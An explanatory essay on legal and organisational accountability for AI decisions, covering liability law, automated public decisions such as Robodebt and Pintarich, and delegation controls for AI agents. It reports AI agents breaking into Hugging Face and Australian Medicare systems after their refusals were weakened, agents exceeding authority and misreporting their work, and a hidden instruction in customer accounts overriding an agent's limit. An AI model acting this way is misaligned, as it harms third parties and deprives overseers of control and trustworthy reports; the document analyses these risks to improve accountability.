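Between businesses, the contract usually determines who bears a loss, and the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI. The claimant has to identify a promise and show that the other side broke it. A promise that the wholesaler's credit agent "uses advanced AI to assess risk" would give the wholesaler very little to sue on. If the provider promised that at least 95 percent of the customers it rated safe would pay in full, the wholesaler could check its ledger to see whether they had.

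Many providers prefer to promise little. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents changed its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term binds only the companies that agreed to it. If Air Canada had bought its chatbot on these terms, Moffatt could still have sued the airline, but the airline would have had trouble recovering the damages from its supplier.

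English courts can refuse to enforce some unreasonable terms that exclude an AI provider's liability, as they can with an adviser's disclaimer. A company that accepts such terms may still have to pay for model errors that only the provider can correct.

### Defective products

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. She has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. Britain's rules cover death, personal injury and damage to private property, and the taskforce thinks they currently apply to AI only when it is built into a physical product. American courts have started to allow such claims against AI companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed a federal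 bill that would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*, 2025).

The European Union has gone further. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether or not it comes inside a physical object. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can presume some of these in her favour:

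- If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control. This exception matters for AI systems, which providers often change after selling them.

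The directive covers injury to people, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and purely financial loss, and companies cannot claim under it. It may therefore greatly help someone injured by a faulty medical AI system, but a wholesaler that loses 200,000 euros on a bad credit decision cannot recover any of that money under it.

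Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a claimant there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer. The national courts would apply their existing law, interpreting it as far as they can to match the directive. The European Commission also proposed rules in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025.

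### Rules against blaming the machine

California has barred the defence that Air Canada seemed to be making. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make anyone automatically liable, since a defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault.

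A claimant may still have to prove that a company knew or intended what its AI did. After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The nonprofit said that companies cannot avoid the consequences just by claiming that an AI did it. Dickinson Wright observes that computer-crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. AB 316 does not remove that requirement.

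Two American senators, Hawley and Chris Murphy, want to change what a claimant or prosecutor has to prove when an AI agent hacks. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would set separate tests for companies that run agents and companies that build them. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

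At a hearing the day before, Hawley had compared AI agents with ordinary products and said that the company that breaks something should pay for it. The bill is narrower, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would apparently avoid liability even if its agent did damage. Under the test for operators, a court would also have to decide whose state of mind makes the agent's conduct reckless, since recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk.

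Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

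### Should a careful company pay?

Hawley predicted that AI companies would take more care in training their models if they had to pay for the harm. Economists have studied for decades whether liability has this effect, using Steven Shavell's comparison of two liability rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under fault-based liability, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

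Suppose the wholesaler saves 40,000 euros a year by replacing a clerk with an agent that reports late payers to a credit agency. The agent makes 20 false reports a year. Each costs a customer 5,000 euros in lost business, for a total of 100,000 euros. A check costing 30,000 euros a year would prevent 16 of these reports, and the remaining four would cost customers 20,000 euros. Assume for now that the clerk made no false reports and that a court would call it careless to skip the check.

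| Choice | Wholesaler's yearly gain or loss under fault-based liability | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the check | −60,000 euros | −60,000 euros |
| Agent with the check | +10,000 euros | −10,000 euros |
| Keep the clerk | 0 | 0 |

Under either rule, the wholesaler would rather pay for the check than for the harm of skipping it, but the choice of rule affects whether it uses the agent at all. Under fault-based liability, the agent is profitable because customers bear the remaining 20,000 euros of harm. If the wholesaler has to pay for that harm too, it keeps the clerk, which is the better result for everyone taken together.

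This assumes that every customer can prove her case. If only a quarter of them could prove that the wholesaler was careless, it would pay just 25,000 euros in damages for skipping the check. It would gain 15,000 euros a year without the check and 10,000 with it, so fault-based liability would no longer give it a financial reason to check. Strict liability avoids this problem because customers do not have to prove carelessness, though they would still have to show that the report was false and caused their loss.

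Real clerks make mistakes too, and their employer has to pay for the careless ones. If the clerk carelessly made six false reports a year, the wholesaler would owe 30,000 euros for them, so it would be 20,000 euros better off using the agent with the check, even under strict liability. Strict liability therefore does not necessarily discourage companies from adopting safer systems, but it could if a company had to pay for all of a system's errors and only for a person's careless ones. For this reason, Ryan Abbott, a law professor and one of the experts the taskforce consulted, argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that systems safer than a reasonable person should face a negligence standard.

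Strict liability also gives the people who might be harmed less reason to protect themselves, though courts can reduce the damages awarded to someone who was careless. Strict liability encourages care only if it falls on someone who can prevent the harm. The wholesaler can lower the agent's limits but cannot retrain the model. If the provider's terms leave the wholesaler to bear the whole cost, the provider has less reason to fix a known fault.

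The figures in the example are invented, and companies also worry about their reputation. Still, the case for strict liability seems strongest when the victim is someone who never agreed to deal with the system and cannot find out how it worked. It is much weaker between two companies that could have negotiated over the risk.

### The trade-credit agent

The wholesaler's agent could harm different people in different ways, and who is liable depends on what it did.

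| What the agent does | Who might claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a customer who then defaults | The wholesaler, against the provider | What the provider promised in the contract |
| Tells a customer it has 90 days to pay instead of 30 | The customer, against the wholesaler | Whether it reasonably relied on the message, as Moffatt did |
| Wrongly tells another supplier that a customer is sound | The supplier, against the wholesaler | Whether the wholesaler assumed responsibility and somebody there was careless |
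| Refuses sole traders on grounds that discrimination law forbids | The traders, against the wholesaler and perhaps the provider | Whether they can show discrimination, and whether local law also covers a vendor |
| Breaks into a customer's accounts to check its cash | The customer, against the wholesaler or the provider | Whether it can prove carelessness or, under many hacking laws, knowledge |

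In the original case, the agent approved 200,000 euros of credit and the customer defaulted. The wholesaler can still claim the debt from the customer, but the claim may be worth little if the customer is insolvent. The new EU directive does not cover the loss, because the wholesaler is a company and the loss is financial. A negligence claim against the provider would be difficult under *Hedley Byrne* unless the provider had sold the wholesaler a specialised credit product. If the contract made the wholesaler solely responsible for the agent's decisions, the wholesaler will probably bear the loss.

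Even a guarantee that 95 percent of customers rated safe will pay would help the wholesaler only if fewer than 95 percent of its own safe-rated customers paid. The finance director can still ask the credit manager why she gave the agent a limit of 200,000 euros when she knew the provider would not pay for an individual bad decision.

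## When a public authority hands a decision to a system

The wholesaler can let an agent grant credit because it is free to risk its own money. A public authority has only the powers that the law gives it, and the law usually gives a power to the holder of a particular office, such as a minister or a tax commissioner. If another person or an AI system uses that power without legal authority, a court can set the decision aside, even if it was a good decision.

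### Powers that belong to an office

Officials normally cannot delegate a power unless a statute lets them, but ministers have far more powers than they could use in person. England's Court of Appeal addressed this problem in 1943 in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*. The owners of a food factory objected that a civil servant, rather than the minister, had decided to requisition it for the war. The court upheld the order. Lord Greene reasoned that when a civil servant acts in the minister's name, the law treats the decision as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for it, and also for giving important work to someone too junior to do it.

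A minister could answer to Parliament for choosing bad software in much the same way. However, the *Carltona* principle assumes a civil servant who can consider the case, and many powers require somebody to do so. If the law gives an official discretion, he must be willing to use it, and he "fetters" that discretion if he follows a fixed rule whatever the applicant tells him.

In 1970 the House of Lords held that a public authority with a great many applications may adopt a rule, as long as it still listens to anyone with something new to say. The judges allowed a British ministry's policy of refusing investment grants for any item costing less than £25, although British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. A program that rejected every item under £25 and gave staff no way to make an exception would fail the requirement to listen. An official who was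 free to depart from an AI system's recommendations but never considered doing so might fail it too.

### A letter that nobody had read

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The power to do that belonged to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a deputy commissioner, and an officer in Hobart had authority to use it in the deputy's name.

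After speaking to Pintarich, the officer typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter in the deputy commissioner's name. The office agreed in the letter to accept 839,115.43 dollars by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of the interest.

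Pintarich argued that the deputy commissioner had already used the power to cancel interest in his favour and could not use it again. The Federal Court of Australia rejected this by two to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority agreed with him that the letter's natural meaning was that his payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay his tax. He had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases unlikely to arise often.

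Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have looked at what the officer did and how it would appear to others. The officer had the necessary authority, was doing his ordinary job and sent something that looked like a decision. Kerr compared him to someone who dictates a letter and signs the typist's faulty version without checking it. He also thought the law could no longer assume a human mental process behind every decision, since Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He did not think every official-looking document counts as a decision, and said people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

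Kerr's approach is better for answerability. Under the majority's test, the outcome depends on what an official was thinking, which the authority can prove much more easily than the citizen can. The majority reasonably worried about letting a faulty template cancel a large debt, but an authority can sometimes avoid that by admitting that its decision was invalid and making a new one. The deputy commissioner chose not to argue this, and maintained that there had never been a decision.

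The majority in *Pintarich* accepted that their description of a decision, which included a mental process, might not suit every legal issue. If a decision always needed a mental process, someone who received a fully automated output might have nothing to rely on and perhaps nothing to challenge. Pintarich's lawyers also tried to argue that the letter bound the tax office as a contract or a promise, but they raised this too late for the court to consider. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for what its chatbot told him, and a different kind of claim might have helped Pintarich too.

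### Statutes that make the output count

Legislators can avoid the problem by deeming a computer's output to be the official's decision. Kerr gave the example of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a program's decisions can stand as the agency's own. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's Migration Act allows for malfunctions, and lets the minister replace a program's decision with one more favourable to the applicant.

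These statutes settle whose decision it is, so the person affected knows whom to challenge. But they cannot supply reasons the official never had. A program can check whether a business name is already registered, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a program to be "satisfied" that cancelling a taxpayer's interest is fair, the sort of judgment the law required in Pintarich's case. A deeming statute may not have helped Pintarich anyway, because the computer had only produced a letter from an officer's entries.

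A deemed decision must also comply with the rest of the law. Australian social security law already treated computer decisions as the official's when the government introduced the scheme later known as Robodebt.

### Robodebt

People on Australian benefits had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held figures for the whole year. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the welfare agency compared the two and asked people to explain any mismatch. If they did not, or could not find old payslips, the agency divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and claimed back any benefit they appeared not to be entitled to on that average. Previously, staff had done more to establish what a person had earned before calculating a debt.

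Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the agency will conclude from this average that it overpaid her by 500 dollars in each of 13 fortnights. It will demand 6,500 dollars that she does not owe.

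In 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million of that from about 381,000 of them.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 on how this had happened. One department ran the scheme, while another was responsible for social security policy and law. Lawyers in the policy department had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that it would not. The commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison, who later became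 prime minister, rejected this finding. The commission also found that the head of the department running the scheme had done nothing of substance on receiving information showing that averaging was illegal.

This is Bovens's problem of many hands, but it was not a responsibility gap, because particular people had the information and the power to stop the scheme, and an inquiry that could compel evidence could identify them. In 2024 the public service's own investigation found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct a total of 97 times. The difficulty was how many years it took to call them to account.

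The central calculation in Robodebt, which is often cited as a warning about AI, was a division that a clerk could do on paper. The program used no machine learning, and anyone who knew the rule could predict its results. A more accurate model or a better explanation of the output would not have made the debts lawful, because people had chosen an assumption that the law did not allow. Automation greatly increased the harm by letting the agency pursue hundreds of thousands of people without an official properly reviewing each case. An AI system could do the same damage, and its mistaken assumption might be harder to find.

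### Canada's rules for systems that only recommend

Officials can also hand over a decision in practice by following whatever a system recommends. In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice had to interpret Article 22 broadly to cover such cases, but Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making expressly covers them. It applies to systems that make an administrative decision or help an officer make one, even if the officer has the final say. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of what is covered.

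| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Recommending that an officer approve or deny a benefit | Checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field |
| Summarising a client's information so that an officer can judge eligibility | Summarising an unclassified news article for staff |
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria the machine defined | Sorting applications by age or province under rules set in legislation |
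| A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |

The system does not have to use AI. Simple rules count if they replace or assist human judgment, but automating a calculation does not. A system that averages incomes should count, even if the department claims that it is only calculating, because the system uses an assumption in place of an officer's judgment about when somebody earned the money.

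The April 2023 version of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) makes the senior official in charge of the programme, or another named person, responsible for meeting its requirements. Before launch, that person must publish an impact assessment using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The department must also tell people beforehand that a system will be involved and explain afterwards how and why the decision was made. At the two highest of the four impact levels, a human must make the final decision.

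The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability and system testing, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The scope guide, which has the same date, still covers systems that only make recommendations.

The directive has large gaps. It excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, so it would not help a Canadian taxpayer in Pintarich's position. It also leaves out systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them. The directive is an instruction to departments rather than a statute, and someone who receives a bad decision has to use whatever appeal already exists.

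### A right to a human decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that something important would be missing even if a department followed all these rules and its system were as accurate as its best officials. A man sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision from a person who understands what the sentence will mean for him and takes responsibility for imposing it. A judge who merely reports a system's conclusion does not do this, and so denies him what philosophers call recognition respect, which everyone deserves simply as a person. Her objection differs from the worry about responsibility gaps because it applies even when the decision is correct and nobody is looking for someone to blame.

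She adds that officials who have to apply a rule to a particular person keep asking whether the rule is right. Robodebt offers some support for this. At least one compliance officer who saw individual files warned senior managers that the debts were wrong, but the managers did not stop the scheme.

But someone waiting for a disability benefit may care more about getting the right answer soon and being able to appeal against a wrong one. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2020 that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would be preferable to a general right to a human one. If 10,000 people qualify for a benefit, officers might take six months and wrongly refuse 10 percent of them, while a system might take a day and wrongly refuse 6 percent. The system would spare 400 people a wrongful refusal, and it would be hard to persuade them that a decision by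 officers would have been more respectful.

Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be better than a long delay, and that people who have suffered from biased officials may prefer it. She wants the public to choose what a right to a human decision should cover.

The right of appeal is the weakest part of the reply. If one in five of the 600 people the system wrongly refused appealed and won, 480 would still go without the benefit. Robodebt's victims could also appeal, and in 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging incomes could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not challenge his decisions in court, but it kept averaging incomes until November 2019.

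Susienka's argument seems strongest when the law asks for a judgment about one person's circumstances and the result could change that person's life. But a right to a human decision is worth little if the human barely looks at the case, and Susienka herself doubts that asking people to approve a system's output would be enough. The human officer in Pintarich did not read the letter. Applicants who are approved have little reason to mind that no one thought hard about their case, and some authorities reserve their officials' time for refusals. Canada's immigration department has used software that can confirm that routine visa applicants are eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application.

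## How an organisation reassigns responsibility

Like Canada's immigration department, a company that installs an AI agent has to choose which decisions to keep for people, and it can take less for granted than with a human delegate. The credit manager can leave a lot unsaid when she authorises her deputy, because he knows roughly what his job covers, he will ask about an unusual case, and she can question him afterwards. The wholesaler needs substitutes for all three before its agent approves any orders.

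| Step | What a human deputy would have provided | How the substitute can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the decisions the system shapes | He knows where his job ends | The list follows the software's manual and misses what staff use it for |
| 2. Reserve the decisions it may not make | He senses when a case is too big for him | A large decision arrives as a series of small ones |
| 3. Name a decision owner who can stop it | His manager can take the job back | The owner has the title but cannot switch the system off |
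| 4. Limit its authority in the connected software | He could lose his job for exceeding his limit | The limit is only an instruction, and the agent's login allows more |
| 5. Set what needs approval | He knocks on the manager's door | Requests come faster than anyone can read them |
| 6. Keep records | He remembers what he did and why | Nobody reads the log |
| 7. Open a route for complaints | Customers can ring him, and he can correct a mistake | Complaints go to someone who sees only the same score |
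| 8. Settle who investigates, notifies and compensates | He tells his manager, who deals with it | Everybody waits for the investigation to finish |

### What the agent may decide

An organisation can easily list only the decisions a system makes outright and miss those it influences. An agent that approves credit may also rank the applications it passes to staff, suggest an amount for each and mark some customers as risky. Staff still decide those cases, but they start from the agent's figure. The credit manager will probably find more of these influences by watching her staff work for a few days than by reading the manual.

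The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos chose which decisions to reserve for people when it gave its internal IT requests to an agent. Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer later checks a sample. It proposes fixes for another 30 percent, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos saved 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees, but the case study does not give the agent's error rate.

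By the same reasoning, the wholesaler might let its agent approve small orders but not report customers to a credit agency, because a false report is hard to take back. The limit on what the agent can approve should apply to everything the customer owes. If the limit were 25,000 euros per order, a customer could run up 200,000 euros of credit in eight orders without a person reviewing any of them.

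Even that does not limit the total. An agent that approves 40 new customers a day at 25,000 euros each commits a million euros a day, or five million by the time somebody reads the log on Friday. A daily cap of 250,000 euros would reduce the week's exposure to 1.25 million.

The decision owner must be able to stop the agent without asking the sales director, whose targets may depend on keeping it running. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Only a link to a human user gives the finance director a person to question, so the wholesaler should record that person's name and a second name to cover holidays. It should also test whether the owner can stop the agent herself, because she lacks that power if she must first spend two hours finding an engineer to switch it off.

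### Limits, approvals and records

The deputy could lose his job, but an AI agent has nothing comparable to lose, so its limits have to work whether or not it follows them. IMDA advises companies to rely on access controls rather than instructions where they can. An instruction not to approve more than 25,000 euros might fail if a customer hides a contrary instruction in its accounts. The limit will still hold if the order system blocks the agent's login from releasing goods above that amount.

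At Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, the human resources director issues the AI agent a credential before each monthly payroll run. The credential specifies which employees' records the agent may use and sets a limit on how much it may transfer. The hardware blocks anything else. It wouldn't catch an error in the credential itself, so somebody has to check the transfer limit each month.

IMDA suggests concentrating approvals on actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. Tencent's coding assistant can read files freely but must ask before it edits them, and permission to edit lasts for one session. It can ask again about a command the user has already allowed if a new version looks suspicious. Requesting approval selectively helps reduce the workload that makes many human reviews worthless. The wholesaler also has to decide what happens if the reviewer is ill. The safe default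 is to give the customer no credit until a person answers.

An agent's own account of its work is a poor record. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. They sorted the failures into 23 kinds, including agents exceeding the authority users had given them and misreporting what they had done. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users judged the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. These findings rest on users' impressions, and people who post complaints on Reddit are not typical. But the findings are a good reason to take the record from the order system, which shows what the agent released, and to save the application, the agent's output, the settings and the model version with it.

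Complaints can reveal good customers whom the agent wrongly turned down, who don't appear in records of defaults. The person handling the complaint needs the original file and the power to change the decision.

The last step contains three jobs that are best kept separate: investigation, notification and compensation. The person who set up the agent shouldn't lead the investigation into it. Notification has to start before anyone knows the cause. A customer who has lost money should not have to wait for compensation while the wholesaler argues with the provider about who was "solely responsible" under the contract.

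### Recommendations that turn into policy

A company can do all this for its agent and still overlook a chatbot whose recommendations have gradually become decisions. Suppose the credit staff change the chatbot's recommendations in 12 of every 100 files in January, but in only 1 of every 100 by December. By then, the sales team has begun quoting its answers to customers, new staff have learned the work from its recommendations, and the finance director has cut a job because files move faster. Each adjustment was sensible, but nobody decided that the chatbot should grant credit.

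To give a deputy the same power, the manager would have had to tell him, and he would have had to accept. The wholesaler can set a trigger to prompt a similarly explicit handover to the tool. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, and warns that a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. It may also mean that the tool has improved, so the rate needs a benchmark. If a careful check of old files shows that the tool gets 5 in 100 wrong, staff who change only 1 in 100 are catching at most a fifth of its mistakes.

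The decision owner must then either give the staff enough time and information to decide for themselves again, or treat the tool as having delegated authority and take it through the eight steps. The trigger fails if she signs the delegation only because going back would mean rehiring someone.

### Many hands

Giving everyone a part can bring back the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Like Bovens, Thompson preferred to judge people individually, by whether each one contributed to the outcome and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He did not excuse an official just because someone else would have done the same in her place, or an adviser just because someone else made the final decision. He rejected putting all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have had little to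 do with the decision. He also rejected spreading it over the whole organisation, because an official who pushed for a bad policy would then be no more responsible than one who objected.

He also noticed that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" can end an inquiry, because people stop asking what the other officials did.

The problem grows when AI agents pass work to each other. Suppose the wholesaler's agent passes an application along a chain of four others that read the accounts, fetch outside data, calculate a score and release the goods, in that order. The five agents come from three companies. If each agent gets 98 percent of cases right, the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chain gets only about 90 percent right (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). About 96 results in every 1,000 are then bad, although each company can truthfully say that its own agents are 98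 percent accurate.

Thompson could assume that everyone who contributed to a decision was a person who could say what they knew. But to examine an AI agent's part in a decision, the finance director has to find the people who configured the agent, and they may never have heard of the wholesaler. If the agents choose their own subcontractors while they work, an agent rather than a person may have selected the one that made the mistake.

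### Google DeepMind's proposal for chains of agents

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose rules for such chains. They define delegation as splitting up a task and also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability.

Each agent should pass on less authority than it holds. The wholesaler's agent may be able to read every customer's file, but it should let the data agent read only this customer's accounts, and only for this task. If the data agent behaves oddly, the system should cancel permissions along the whole chain.

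A homeowner whose new wiring fails complains to the building contractor, who complains to the electrician. Similarly, if agent A gives a task to B and B gives part of it to C, B must be responsible to A for the whole task. B checks C's work and sends A a signed statement that it has done so. A then checks the statement and B's own work. To make this possible, the delegating agent should divide a task into pieces whose results it can check.

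A very long chain still leaves what Tomašev and colleagues call an accountability vacuum, since nobody can expect the person at the start to audit the seventh subcontractor. They propose "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. A permanent record shows who delegated what to whom.

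Since an AI agent is not a legal person, a firebreak works only if a company has agreed to pay on the agent's behalf. The paper suggests that agents could post a bond before they start work. In one example, an agent offers to do a job for 5 dollars in digital currency and posts a bond of 50 cents. The amounts are only illustrative, but a bond scaled to the price of a credit check would cover almost none of a 200,000-euro default.

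Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, so they have not shown that the design works. A signed statement proves that B claimed to have checked C's work, but B may have checked it badly. The design also needs agents that notice when a permissible request is ambiguous enough to query, and people who think before they grant fresh authority. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests will start approving them by habit.

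The common technical standards did not support much of this when the paper appeared. Under one standard for coordination between agents, a task counted as complete once an agent marked it complete. A standard for payments let a person cap what an agent could spend, but provided no way to check the quality of what the agent bought. Until such gaps close, the wholesaler's simplest protection is to forbid its agent from using subcontractors that nobody at the company has approved.

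### Teams in Singapore, named managers in Britain

Singapore's framework gives companies much of the practical advice they need for the eight steps. The government launched it in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's release *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

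British financial regulation assigns responsibility by person rather than by technology. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

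| | Singapore's framework | Britain's senior managers regime |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any organisation that deploys AI agents | Financial firms, whether or not they use AI |
| Force | Voluntary guidance | Law |
| Who answers | The organisation, which divides duties among leaders, product teams, security teams and users | Named managers whom a regulator has approved |
| Written record | An entry for each agent, tied to a user, department or supervising agent | A statement of each manager's responsibilities and, in banks, a map of the whole firm |
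| After a failure | No penalty under the framework itself | The regulator can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps |

To hold a manager liable for a failure in her area, the regulator has to prove that she did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in her position.

A manager who relies on a supplier can still be held responsible for overseeing it, as happened at the British bank TSB. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a sister company, SABIS, had built and was going to run. Many customers could not get into their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised SABIS properly or had enough assurance that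 SABIS was ready. He could not defend himself just by saying that SABIS had done the work. The same reasoning would apply to a bank manager who installed an AI agent on the provider's assurance that it was ready.

The two approaches would work well together. British law makes a manager answer for an AI agent but gives little detail on what reasonable steps she should take with one, and Singapore's framework could provide a list of those steps.

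### Whether personal accountability changes conduct

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the British regime, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey did not measure misconduct. The regulators have fined few senior managers under the regime, which could mean that managers behave better or that cases are hard to prove.

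Stronger evidence comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of nineteenth-century New England banks after states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws applied to new marriages, so a banker who married after the change had less to lose if his bank failed than one who had married before it. Banks run by men with this protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The study concerns the risk of losing family money, which is a much cruder pressure than having to explain a decision to a regulator.

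An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, is closer to the credit manager's situation. Participants used an automated aid in a simulated flight task, and some were told they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid too much. In the experiment on emissions figures by Beck and colleagues, a small cash bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but expecting to explain oneself may help where a bonus does not.

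Together, these studies make it likely that personal accountability affects how carefully people work. None of them tested whether naming an owner makes an AI agent safer. A manager who fears a fine might spend her time collecting signatures from colleagues instead of looking for faults.

### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are a useful test of the eight steps because the company understood the technology as well as anybody. Its choices before the July break-in at Hugging Face, such as weakening its agents' refusals, all concerned the limits on the agents' authority. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its earlier runs and found that another agent had broken into Australian government websites in June (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

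Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the main case from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data from it. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

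OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach. The company waited at least another 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email, about three months after the breach.

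OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. This is a reasonable concern, since a premature warning can alarm people needlessly, but OpenAI could have sent a two-sentence notice in August saying that an agent had got into the portal and that details would follow. Kwon accepted that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

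He apologised on the company's behalf, but his "we" doesn't identify who decided to wait or show whether anyone at OpenAI had the job of telling Australia by a fixed date. Thompson's warning about leaders who take responsibility applies here, because an apology for the whole company doesn't establish which person should act differently next time.

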